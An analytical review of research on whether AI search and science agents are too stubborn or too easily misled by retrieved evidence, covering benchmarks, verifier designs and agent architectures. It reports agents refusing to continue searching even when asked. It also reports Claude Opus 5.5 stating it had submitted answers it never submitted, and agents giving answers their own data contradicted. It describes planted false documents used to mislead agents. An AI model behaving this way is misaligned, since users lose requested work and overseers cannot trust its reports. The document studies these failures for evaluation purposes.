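To tell whether an agent answered too soon, researchers need to know whether it had enough evidence when it answered. WebDetective, the benchmark in *Demystifying Deep Search*, makes this easier to measure with 200 questions and a modified copy of Wikipedia. One question asks for the father of Kane Cornes. The agent has to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then Nicole's husband Graham. The program hides each name until the agent opens the previous page in the chain, so the researchers know which facts it has found.

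An agent may already know some of the facts it didn't look up. The researchers therefore ask the model about each missing fact separately, for instance by asking it to complete "Kane Cornes has brother". If the agent has found or knows every fact in the chain, they count its evidence as sufficient. They also count it as sufficient if the agent took a different route and a judge can answer the question from the pages it visited.

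They then score separately how well the agent uses sufficient evidence and how well it declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient. GPT-5, one of the strongest of the 25 models in the 2025 test, has scores that work out to these counts:

| Evidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (158 questions) | 88 | 69 | 1 |
| Insufficient (42 questions) | 13 | 27 | 2 |

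GPT-5 answered 40 of the 42 questions for which it lacked sufficient evidence, as the fifth explanation would predict. But 69 of its 96 wrong answers came when it had sufficient evidence, so most of its errors weren't due to stopping before it had the facts. Some may still be failures to check, because an agent can have every fact it needs and never compare them with its answer. The test for sufficient evidence is also lenient, because a model may know a fact when asked directly but fail to recall it during a long search.

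Some agents in the benchmark gave up too early. After a few unsuccessful searches, they decided the answer was unavailable and refused to continue, even when asked. One found that Chad was Kane's brother but would not open Chad's page.

### A verifier that checks each claim

The same researchers built an agent design called EvidenceLoop, which checks an answer before accepting it. The agent has to split its answer into separate claims and link each one to a stored source. Another model call, the verifier, then retrieves the full sources and checks three things:

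1. Each source supports the claim linked to it.
2. The claims together support the answer.
3. The answer addresses the original question.

If any check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can continue searching within its remaining budget. If all three succeed, the search ends.

The verifier would probably have caught the Tarrowby error at step 3. The agent could link "Vale came from Aldmoor" to the biography, but it had no source for "Vale designed the bridge". It would have had to look for one and might then have found Reeve. However, the verifier checks only for support, so if the agent had first found a travel site that credited Vale, the claim would have passed and the search would have ended before reaching the county history.

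EvidenceLoop raised accuracy from 20.5% to 28.5% with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 19.0% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air. Only part of this gain came from the verifier, because the design also runs several searches in parallel and stores evidence in a shared memory. With DeepSeek-R1, removing the verifier lowered the score for finding evidence from 71.5 to 68.6 and the score for using it from 25.0 to 23.5. The test had 200 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. In an earlier test with DeepSeek-R1, the score for declining to answer when evidence was insufficient went from 18.8 to 18.0 with the full design.

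### Whether training rewards checking

One argument for the fifth explanation is that models learn during training to skip checks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess scores as high as a carefully checked answer. If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing also never scores lower than abstaining.

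It would be too strong to say that such training gives the model no reason to verify, because checking can turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose the model's first answer is correct with probability *p*. A check corrects a wrong answer with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *e*, and uses up resources worth *c*. On average, the check changes the score by

$$(1-p)d - pe - c$$

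Suppose that checking carries no penalty, corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would gain 6 percentage points in accuracy from checking, while one that is right 95% of the time would lose about 2. Training on questions that the model usually gets right could therefore discourage checking, and the model might then skip it on harder questions too.

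Park and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that each model had a characteristic pattern of tool use across the benchmark, and they infer that it comes largely from training. But they compared finished models that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their results whether rewarding final answers causes early stopping.

The GPT-5 mini results suggest that how much a model checks can vary with its reasoning setting, even when its training is the same. The model gave wrong answers without opening anything on 52% of MuSiQue questions at the lowest setting, but on only 12% at the medium setting.

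Rewarding a model for using evidence can also change its behavior. But the small model that Zhao and colleagues trained this way improved mostly at citing sources, so this kind of reward may mainly teach the parts of checking that are easy to show in an answer.

### The cost of checking

Checking before answering uses up searches and can leave the user without an answer. Nemotron, for example, sometimes kept searching until it reached its limit, even though the decisive passage was already in its context. ExecutionRAG nearly doubled the cost per MuSiQue question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064, and its agents abstained more often.

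Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured both the costs and the benefits. They gave 11 models multi-hop chemistry questions and compared two set-ups. In one, the model received all the necessary evidence at once. In the other, it could search up to five times, writing a partial answer as it went:

| Model | Accuracy, all evidence at once | Accuracy, repeated search | Output tokens, all evidence at once | Output tokens, repeated search |
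|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 713 | 5,593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9% | 87.7% | 552 | 3,525 |
| Mistral Large | 72.6% | 75.3% | 14 | 513 |

All 11 models were more accurate with repeated search, though some of the gain may come from writing out partial answers. The paper also reports that some newer models often skipped the later searches and did worse than older ones.

Searching also made the models give wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

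These drawbacks are a reason to use READ-GATE selectively. Roh and Han suggest checking an agent's logs for how often it searches and then answers without opening any results, which requires no answer key. An agent that does this often is a good candidate for READ-GATE, but the method may only slow down an agent that already reads reliably.

Stricter rules added little benefit in their tests. One version also rejected answers when the opened passages mentioned too few of the names in the question. It was 3 points more accurate than READ-GATE on HotpotQA and 1 point more accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 100 questions from each, but it interrupted the agent about twice per question.

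## Are agents too stubborn or too easily persuaded?

The five explanations account for why agents keep wrong answers. Other experiments seem to find the opposite fault, where a model gives up a right answer because a document, tool or user contradicts it. Engineers need to know which fault their agent has, because training it to revise more readily would reduce the first but worsen the second.

### Answers that survive reversed evidence

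The clearest evidence of stubbornness comes from Zhang and Li's biology agents. One question asks which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The correct option is PECAM1. The researchers swapped its values with those of another option, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7. Six agents completed 16 runs with the swapped data, choosing PAX7 in five and staying with PECAM1 in 11. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents kept the original answer in 30% of runs with reversed data.

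The agents often noticed a problem but did not act on it. After Zhang and Li deleted the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the original answer anyway.

The multiple-choice format explains part of this, because it gave the agents no way to decline to answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with deleted evidence, 6% with reversed data, and none with intact data. With reversed data, the credit they earned for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%, so being forced to choose doesn't explain most of the cases where they kept that answer.

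Prior knowledge explains more. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The data supported the same options as before, but the Claude agents could no longer use what they knew about the genes:

| | Gene names visible | Gene names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed data | 58% | 93% |

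The agents could evidently read the reversed data, since they followed it almost every time when they had no expectation about the answer. The main experiment fits less well with the idea that expectations kept them from following it, because agents followed reversals about as often on questions they had answered correctly without data (62%) as on the others (57%).

Some agents openly overruled the data. Sonnet 5 found the gene RHO far more active in cones than in rods, two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Biologists know RHO as a rod gene, so the agent decided a column in the data was mislabelled and answered rods. Zhang and Li object that agents distrusted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. Here, though, the agent was right to be suspicious, because the data were false.

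### Correct answers that give way

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tests the opposite danger in 3,175 HotpotQA runs by three models. Each run included one tool result corrupted in one of six ways, followed by uncorrupted results. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about 63% of the recoveries, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent but false.

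These figures are weak evidence that agents are gullible, because only 12.5% of the judged runs ended with a wrong answer, and some of those might have failed in a rerun without the corruption. They are also weak evidence of good judgement, because an agent could come across the right passage later, or remember the answer, without doubting the false one. An agent that ignores a document because it remembers the answer counts as a success in this test but as a failure in Zhang and Li's.

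Models are much easier to mislead when they have only one document and cannot search further, as Jeripity Venkata found with single false sentences. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models with more elaborate false documents on psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models still gave the document's answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned the conflict, but Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes pointed it out and then adopted the false answer. Zhang and Li's agents also noticed a problem but kept their answer, so noticing a conflict doesn't determine whether a model will change its answer.

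Wrong tool results can do similar harm. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that answer questions about images. In 309 sampled cases, the agent had the right answer before a tool gave it a wrong result, and in 43 of those cases (13.9%) it switched to a wrong answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, looked for the conditions under which tools do harm. They gave three mid-sized models multiple-choice questions with and without access to Python and Wikipedia, and measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer before and after using a tool. They also estimated how strongly the tool-assisted context supported that answer. In their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the results depended on which was stronger:

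| Model's belief in the correct answer before using the tool | Average change in that belief | Right answers turned wrong, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than the support from the tool | +22.7 points | 0.5% |
| Stronger than the support from the tool | −11.3 points | 15.2% |

Part of this contrast is automatic. A model that starts out wrong has no right answer to lose, and one that starts out nearly certain can mostly only become less certain. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the changes in belief among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. In the group with the stronger beliefs, confidence in the correct answer fell from above 50% to below it in 15.3% of cases, compared with 10.2% after shuffling. About two thirds of the losses would therefore have been expected, but the rest is too large to be chance.

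Even correct tool output could lead the model to a wrong answer. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. At first, the model was 99% sure of an option that accepted both the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula. Python confirmed both, but the model then switched to the option with only the number, again with 99% confidence.

When people examined 240 wrong tool-assisted answers, the most common problem, at 35%, was that the model's answer contradicted the tool's evidence. That looks more like ignoring evidence than trusting it too much. In another 25%, the model treated irrelevant evidence as support.

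Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model should give outside evidence no weight when its belief in the correct answer is already stronger than the expected support from that evidence. An agent can't apply this rule directly, because it doesn't know which answer is correct. If it instead ignored evidence against all its confident beliefs, it would also keep its confident mistakes, which most need correcting.

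### What a single revision rate hides

Most of these experiments test only one kind of case, either true evidence against a wrong answer or false evidence against a right one. Suppose researchers test two invented agents on both, with 100 runs of each:

| | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Document right, agent wrong** | Corrected: Agent A 80, Agent B 50 | Too stubborn: Agent A 20, Agent B 50 |
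| **Document wrong, agent right** | Too easily persuaded: Agent A 20, Agent B 50 | Holds firm: Agent A 80, Agent B 50 |

Each agent changes its answer in 100 of the 200 runs, so their revision rates are the same. But Agent A ends up right in 160 runs and Agent B in only 100. Agent B would look stubborn to researchers who supplied only true documents and gullible to those who supplied only false ones.

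The same problem affects tests of possible remedies. Zhao and colleagues gave models each misleading clue in several wordings. Clues overturned 69% of correct answers on average when the prompt presented them as part of a reflection, but 19% when it presented them as tool results and limited how much authority they should have. Wording clearly matters, but all the clues were misleading and came from cases in which a tool had already done harm. The second wording may have made the models less willing to accept any clue, without helping them spot bad ones.

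Signal-detection theory separates these two possibilities. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out, *sensitivity* measures how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, and the *criterion* measures how much evidence the observer needs before acting. Here, let *H* be the share of true documents that change the agent's answer and *F* the share of false ones that do. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

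where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Agent A has a sensitivity of 1.68 and Agent B has a sensitivity of zero. Both have a criterion of zero, which means that neither leans towards changing or keeping its answers.

Now suppose that engineers make Agent A more willing to revise without improving its sensitivity. For it to correct 95% of its wrong answers instead of 80%, the formula implies that it would also give up about 48% of its right answers to false documents, instead of 20%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the contradicting documents are right:

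| Share of contradicting documents that are right | Final accuracy, original Agent A | Final accuracy, more willing Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 93% |
| 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 73% |

Engineers who made an agent more willing to revise its conclusions would see a large improvement if they tested it only on documents that were not written to deceive. But someone who wants the agent to give a false answer can publish pages that its searches are likely to return. For the questions that person chooses, the share of true documents could be far lower than in the engineers' tests, and the agent's greater willingness to revise would make it easier to mislead.

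Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, measured the trade-off between correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones in small models from 2023 and 2024. They varied how much weight a model gave to a document, from none to more than usual, and tested questions that the model reliably got right or wrong by itself. When Llama3-8B gave the document three quarters of the weight instead of none, it corrected 71% of its wrong answers, up from 2%, but kept only 18% of its right answers against false documents, down from 92%. With the document at its usual weight, Mistral-7B corrected 91% of its wrong answers but kept only 5% of its right ones.

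No fixed rule that Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested avoided the problem. They kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. Their score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If a share π of contexts is right, a fixed rule scores

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(\text{right contexts}) + (1-\pi)\,S(\text{wrong contexts})$$

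With a Qwen model, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 when the context was correct, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Methods that relied on the model's memory did less badly with wrong contexts but lost much of the benefit of correct ones.

One method gives a document more weight the more the document disagrees with the model. In tests with a Llama model, this method scored highest of the methods tested when the document was right and among the lowest when it was wrong. For wrong documents, the extra weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375 on average) or not (0.367). Strong disagreement means that either the model or the document is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which.

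### Whether one fault explains both

Agent B is both too stubborn and too easily persuaded, only because it can't distinguish good documents from bad ones. If real agents resemble it, the two groups of studies don't conflict, because each measured a different effect of the same weakness.

Mistral-7B comes close to this description, since it gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. (Jiang and colleagues required an exact match, so the model did not necessarily adopt the false answer every time it lost a right one.)

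Newer models provide similar evidence, though it concerns criticism by users rather than documents. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models judge whether code met a list of requirements. A user then complained without naming anything that failed. The models' confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, and they reversed 12.2% of their correct verdicts that a requirement was met.

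Bui also gave models hints about their answers to exam questions. Half the hints corrected a mistake, and half challenged a right answer. Models told to stand firm resisted more of the mistaken hints, but only by rejecting more of the valid ones too. Averaged over the two kinds of hint, four models responded correctly 57% to 72% of the time, while a model that couldn't tell valid hints from mistaken ones would score 50%. Scores rose by 6 to 7 points when the models recorded their claims and confidence before seeing the hint. A model's willingness to revise can therefore change separately from its ability to tell good criticism from bad.

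*NoteVQA* (2026) shows how one run can look like both faults at once. The benchmark consists of 252 questions that users of a Chinese social network asked about their photos. Qwen3.5-397B answered them once from the photo and question alone, and once as a search agent:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without search** | 62 | 28 |
| **Wrong without search** | 33 | 129 |

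Searching corrected 33 errors and introduced 28, for a net gain of only 2 percentage points. The agent lost 31% of the answers that the model had got right without searching and corrected 20% of those it had got wrong. Stubbornness appears to explain most of the losses, even though these rates make the agent look too easily misled. A judge model attributed 21 of the 28 losses to a loop in which the agent settled on a wrong hypothesis early and then searched for support.

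The comparison is limited because the two answers came from separate runs, so the agent was never shown its correct answer and then persuaded to abandon it. Some answers would also have changed on a rerun without search, and the judge was the same model as the agent. Only 5.7% of the pages the agent visited contained useful evidence, so in many of the loops the agent may have found nothing that could correct its answer.

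An inability to tell true documents from false ones is a less convincing explanation when the two look the same. Zhang and Li removed any trace of their edits from the files, and Jiang and colleagues made false documents by replacing one name in true ones. In such tests, an agent can only weigh its confidence in its own answer against how often documents of that kind are right, so it would do better if that confidence were better founded.

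Models do have some of that self-knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Llama followed false sentences more often when its own answer was wrong than when it was right. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports the same pattern with user opinions, which swayed models more easily when their first answer was wrong. The models may only have been less sure of their wrong answers, so neither result shows that they could judge the document or the user.

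The two faults can also have separate causes. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice, but was also too confident in its own earlier answer when it could see that answer. These biases have opposite effects, and an agent could have both even if it judged sources perfectly. Poor discrimination therefore describes many agents' performance well, but it may not have a single cause that one repair could fix.

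### A test that would settle the dispute

None of these studies measured both kinds of error in the same web-search agent, using true and false documents of equal quality. Most of the methods needed for such a test already exist. Pagadala and colleagues ran the same 100 questions with no hint, a wrong hint and a correct hint, so their set-up can start an agent from either a right or a wrong answer. Pham Van and Tran's benchmark lets researchers change the evidence while keeping the question fixed.

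Combining the two would give three conditions in which a document contradicts the agent:

| Agent's answer | Document | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | Adopt the document's answer |
| Wrong | False, with a different wrong answer | Not adopt the document's answer |
| Right | False | Keep its own answer |

Comparing the top two rows would show whether the agent can judge documents, because its answer is equally wrong in both. Comparing the bottom two would show whether it knows when its own answer is reliable, because the document is false in both. Most existing tests compare only the top row with the bottom row, which differ in both the agent's answer and the document.

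After reading the document, the agent should be free to search an otherwise genuine collection, as it would in ordinary use. Researchers would also need to run the agent repeatedly without any contradicting document to find out how often its answer changes anyway.

Evaluations should vary user pressure separately from evidence. Otherwise, an agent that gives in to a confident user could appear to have responded to evidence. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tests the same claim in four ways: with new evidence, with pressure from someone who wants a particular conclusion, with both, and with neither.

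If agents are mainly too stubborn, they should adopt few false answers but miss many true ones, showing good sensitivity and a high criterion. If they are mainly too easily persuaded, they should adopt most answers, true or false, showing good sensitivity and a low criterion. If the problem is poor discrimination, sensitivity should be close to zero, and instructions to be more open or more firm should change only the criterion. The results could well depend on how accurately the model answers questions on the subject without retrieved documents.

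The false documents would need flaws that a careful reader could find, such as an impossible date or a claim that another page in the collection disproves. Otherwise no agent could tell them from the true ones, and a sensitivity of zero would not be evidence about the agent's judgment. People using the same documents and search tool could provide a benchmark for how well the true and false documents can be told apart.

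## Does the fault lie in the model or in the agent design?

When an agent keeps an answer that its retrieved documents contradict, an engineer can replace the language model or rewrite the program around it. If the fault lies in the model, new prompts and tools will help little, and the model needs better training. If the fault lies in the agent design, the same model should revise its answers once the program makes it compare them with the evidence.

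### The case for the model

The main evidence for blaming the model comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for precipitates. Each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) ran in two agent designs. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls as ordinary text. In structured tool calling, it sends each call in a fixed format.

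To study the agents' reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of about 620 runs and draw links between them. It read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages and had to support each label with a quotation. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for set patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Some evidence that no later step takes up | 68% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 71% |
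| A hypothesis revised after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

They also measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with short diagnostic questions, and fitted a statistical model that predicted an agent's success from those abilities, the task and the agent design. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and agent design for 1.5%.

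In a further experiment, agents started with part of an earlier run in their context and continued as if the work were their own. The tasks were ones that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, and the replayed part was either the first one or two steps of a run or everything except its last one or two. When the task was to build a program that predicts material properties, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. When the task was to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole successful run.

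Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that ignoring evidence is a property of the underlying model and that better agent designs alone cannot repair it.

### What the labelled runs can show

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence, meaning that it left at least one result unused. An agent with a 5% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 64% of runs with 20 results, so longer runs look worse on this measure. Claude, which succeeded most often and made the most tool calls, left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for gpt-oss.

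The labelling could also inflate the figure. The prompt instructed the labelling model to leave out uncertain links, and each missing link can make an agent look as if it ignored something. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels in a sample of 25 runs, but they mostly judged labels the model had already produced, so their agreement reveals little about the links it left out.

The 26% is easy to misread. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* presents it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. It is actually the share of all runs that contain such a revision, including runs in which nothing contradicted the agent. It also largely repeats the 71% figure, because only 29% of runs contain any revision at all. To learn whether agents resist contradiction, it is more useful to compare the runs that contain a revision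 after a refutation with those that leave a contradiction unresolved:

| Model | Revised after a refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 8% |

(A run can appear in both columns. A passage in the paper's appendix gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which contradict the table it cites.)

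These figures support the view that the fault lies in the model in one respect, since Claude revised after a refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o in the same design. Similarly, GPT-4.1 recovered from corrupted tool results far more often than Llama-3.3-70B. The figures don't suggest that agents usually refuse to revise.

But the labels don't rule out an effect of agent design, because all the labelled runs used ReAct. The closest comparison comes from a separate set of 773 runs that experts marked by hand. They recorded Claude recognising a dead end and changing course 77 times with ReAct and 44 times with tool calling, although they made about the same total number of marks for each design. For GPT-4o, the counts were 27 and 28. The design may have affected how often Claude backtracked, or ReAct may only have led it to report backtracking more often.

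### What the 1.5% leaves out

The 1.5% describes success at tasks and not revision, and it is an average over the three language models. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight statistical models, but none of them allowed a design to help one language model more than another. Averaging their published scores over all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty shows why that matters:

| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
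|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 32% |

Changing the design moved gpt-oss from far below GPT-4o to well above it. Formatting probably explains much of this change, because 41% of gpt-oss's runs contained malformed responses, such as a missing tag at the end of a ReAct message. The design clearly affected whether the agent worked at all, but the result gives no reason to think it affected how the model weighed evidence.

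A share of variance also depends on which options the researchers compare. The two designs here keep the whole history in the context and differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, while the three models differ widely in ability. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge they left out designs with separate planning, summaries or several agents, so their data can't rule out that a more elaborate design would help.

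The replayed runs even provide some evidence for the importance of design. When agents received nearly all of a failed run, their success at identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less, on tasks they otherwise solved at least a fifth of the time. The model was the same, and the design controls what stays in its context. A program that discarded the failed history might have restored the agent's chances, which is the idea behind designs that backtrack. (In the ion task, the failed run could also have used up some of the limited sample.)

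All three models are now well behind the strongest ones, but newer models still have the problem. Zhang and Li found that agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often kept their answers when the data supported different ones.

### Newer models in a single agent design

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, with the same prompt, tools and limits. The agent heats a sample of unknown material and fits a simulator to the temperatures it measures. It then reports the material's properties, each with a range it is 95% sure contains the true value.

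In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacks some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. The simulator's predictions then miss the measurements in a regular pattern, which is evidence against the assumption that the simulator is right. An agent that drops this assumption can look for conditions in which the missing physics hardly matters, for instance by heating the sample gently. The table shows how often the stated ranges contained the true value in these tasks:

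| Model and reasoning setting | Range contained the true value | Median output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 47,200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 38% | 70,000 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, default | 20% | 15,900 |

With the design fixed, the choice of model made a very large difference, much larger than that of advice in the prompt. Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider, but this had no effect. Explicitly describing Astra's strategy brought the models' estimates closer to the truth, but the share of ranges containing the true value rose by only 0 to 7 percentage points.

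The reasoning setting had a much larger effect on Opus 5.5, whose score rose from 62% to 97% while it wrote about 13 times as much. An engineer chooses this setting, so Opus's poor default result does not show what the model can do. But more reasoning isn't enough by itself, since Qwen wrote even more and still did badly.

The experiment also shows how a limit in the design can look like a fault in the model. At its maximum setting, Opus hit a token limit and submitted no answer in 33 of 198 runs, although in 16 of them it wrote that it had. With twice the token limit, it submitted an answer in 22 of those 33 runs.

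Models of similar strength can fail in different ways. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same invented physical worlds to investigate. In four of Opus's failed runs, the agent could not tell a real effect from measurement noise, so it could dismiss a contradicting signal. None of GPT-5.5's runs failed this way, but four runs are too few to show that the models consistently differ.

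### What the models find difficult

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* comes closer to identifying the ability that models lack. Its agents ran experiments on invented gene networks to find a hidden fault. In 91% of the sessions where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, the agent ran at least one that did. Yet it named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The researchers then gave seven models existing evidence with varying amounts of help:

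| What the model received | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| One result that contradicts its current hypothesis, with the predictions of both hypotheses | 94–100% |
| The whole record, both hypotheses and their predictions | 88–100% |
| The whole record and both hypotheses, without predictions | 51–74% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% |

Even GPT-4o, one of the models in the Ríos-García study, revised its hypothesis every time in the first version. The models had little trouble giving up a hypothesis when the prompt showed both the hypothesis's prediction and the actual result. They did much worse when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

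This result doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the model or the agent design. A program can require a model to write down what each hypothesis predicts, but the correct predictions in this experiment came from the researchers' simulation, which an ordinary agent would not have. Prompting for a comparison can also cause unnecessary revisions. GPT-4o changed its hypothesis after 13 of 43 results that didn't favour either hypothesis.

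Giving up a wrong idea may also be easier than finding the right one. In the open-ended version of *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), which tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, every agent with the complete evidence against an accepted doctrine rejected it, but no agent with the complete evidence for the replacement stated it.

A search agent often has an easier task, because documents tend to state their conclusions outright. But it still has to work out what follows when a page contradicts an intermediate step. In the Tarrowby Bridge run, the county history doesn't mention Edith Vale's home town. The agent has to infer that if Thomas Reeve designed the bridge, the page it found about Vale's origins, though accurate, no longer answers the question.

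### A design that requires the agent to update its beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, kept the model fixed and changed the design. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol is a set of tools that an agent must use to manage its hypotheses:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis and states how probable it is, with a reason.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence for, against or neither.
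3. It states a new probability. For computed results, the program accepts a change only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
4. It can declare the hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it shelves it and gives a reason.

In one experiment, GPT-5.5 agents had to determine which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why. Three runs used the protocol. Three others used an ordinary planning agent with the same computational tools, which alternated between making a plan and carrying it out. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never stated a belief and then updated it. The protocol agent went through the full cycle, and in 78% of cases its next step after recording evidence was to update a belief.

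Some of this contrast comes from how Takahara and Mizoguchi counted updates. They recorded one whenever the protocol's belief-updating tool changed a probability. The planning agent had no such tool, so it could have revised a belief without stating a new probability. They also did not test whether the protocol made conclusions more accurate. Bui provides some evidence that it might, since Gemini models responded more accurately to hints when they had recorded their claims and confidence beforehand.

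The protocol's recorded runs do not show that it helps an agent drop a confident mistake. The agent's confidence in some hypotheses did change, including one that fell from 50% to 14% after testing. But across three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have chosen its confident hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely enough.

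Weaker models also used the protocol less. GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 ran computations without attaching the results to any hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi therefore see the design and the model's ability as complementary.

### Retrieval designs on the same questions

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared four designs on the same 921 questions, with GPT-5 mini as the model in each:

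- **Single-pass retrieval:** the model answers from ten retrieved passages.
- **Iterative search:** the agent decides whether to search again.
- **Debate:** ten copies of the model read one passage each and argue, and a further copy combines their answers.
- **Recursive reading:** the model uses code to go through a larger set of texts on the topic, piece by piece.

Korn then added one false document claiming that the sources with the correct answer were out of date. Without it, single-pass retrieval, iterative search and recursive reading had each answered about 92% of the questions correctly. Of the questions each design had answered correctly, single-pass retrieval now gave the false answer to 81.9% and recursive reading to 24.4%, with iterative search in between. The debate design gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even without the false document, perhaps partly because the version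 tested differed from the original.

The model was constant, so the 58-point gap must come from the designs. But the gap doesn't show that recursive reading makes a model better at weighing evidence, because the recursive design also gave the model more text, probably including more passages with the correct answer. A design that ignored every page that contradicted its conclusion would also have done very well in this test.

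*ConflictRAG* (2026) also found that design had a large effect. On questions with conflicting sources, a program with separate steps for detecting and resolving conflicts scored 71.4%, compared with 53.4% for standard retrieval. Replacing the model inside that program changed the score by at most 4.2 points.

This is nearly the reverse of what Ríos-García and colleagues found, and the models and designs each study chose to compare probably explain much of the disagreement. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two similar designs and three models of very different ability. *ConflictRAG* compared designs with and without steps for handling conflicts, using three models that date from about the same time (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In each study, the factor that varied more appeared to matter more.

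### Larger comparisons of models and designs

Other studies from 2026 tested many models in many agent designs, though they measured success at general and programming tasks instead of revision. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap in scores between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst designs. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five designs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score of 65.3% in different designs. Depending on the design, scores typically differed from a model's own average by 1.4 to 4.7 points, but one model scored 9.2 points below its average in Claude Code.

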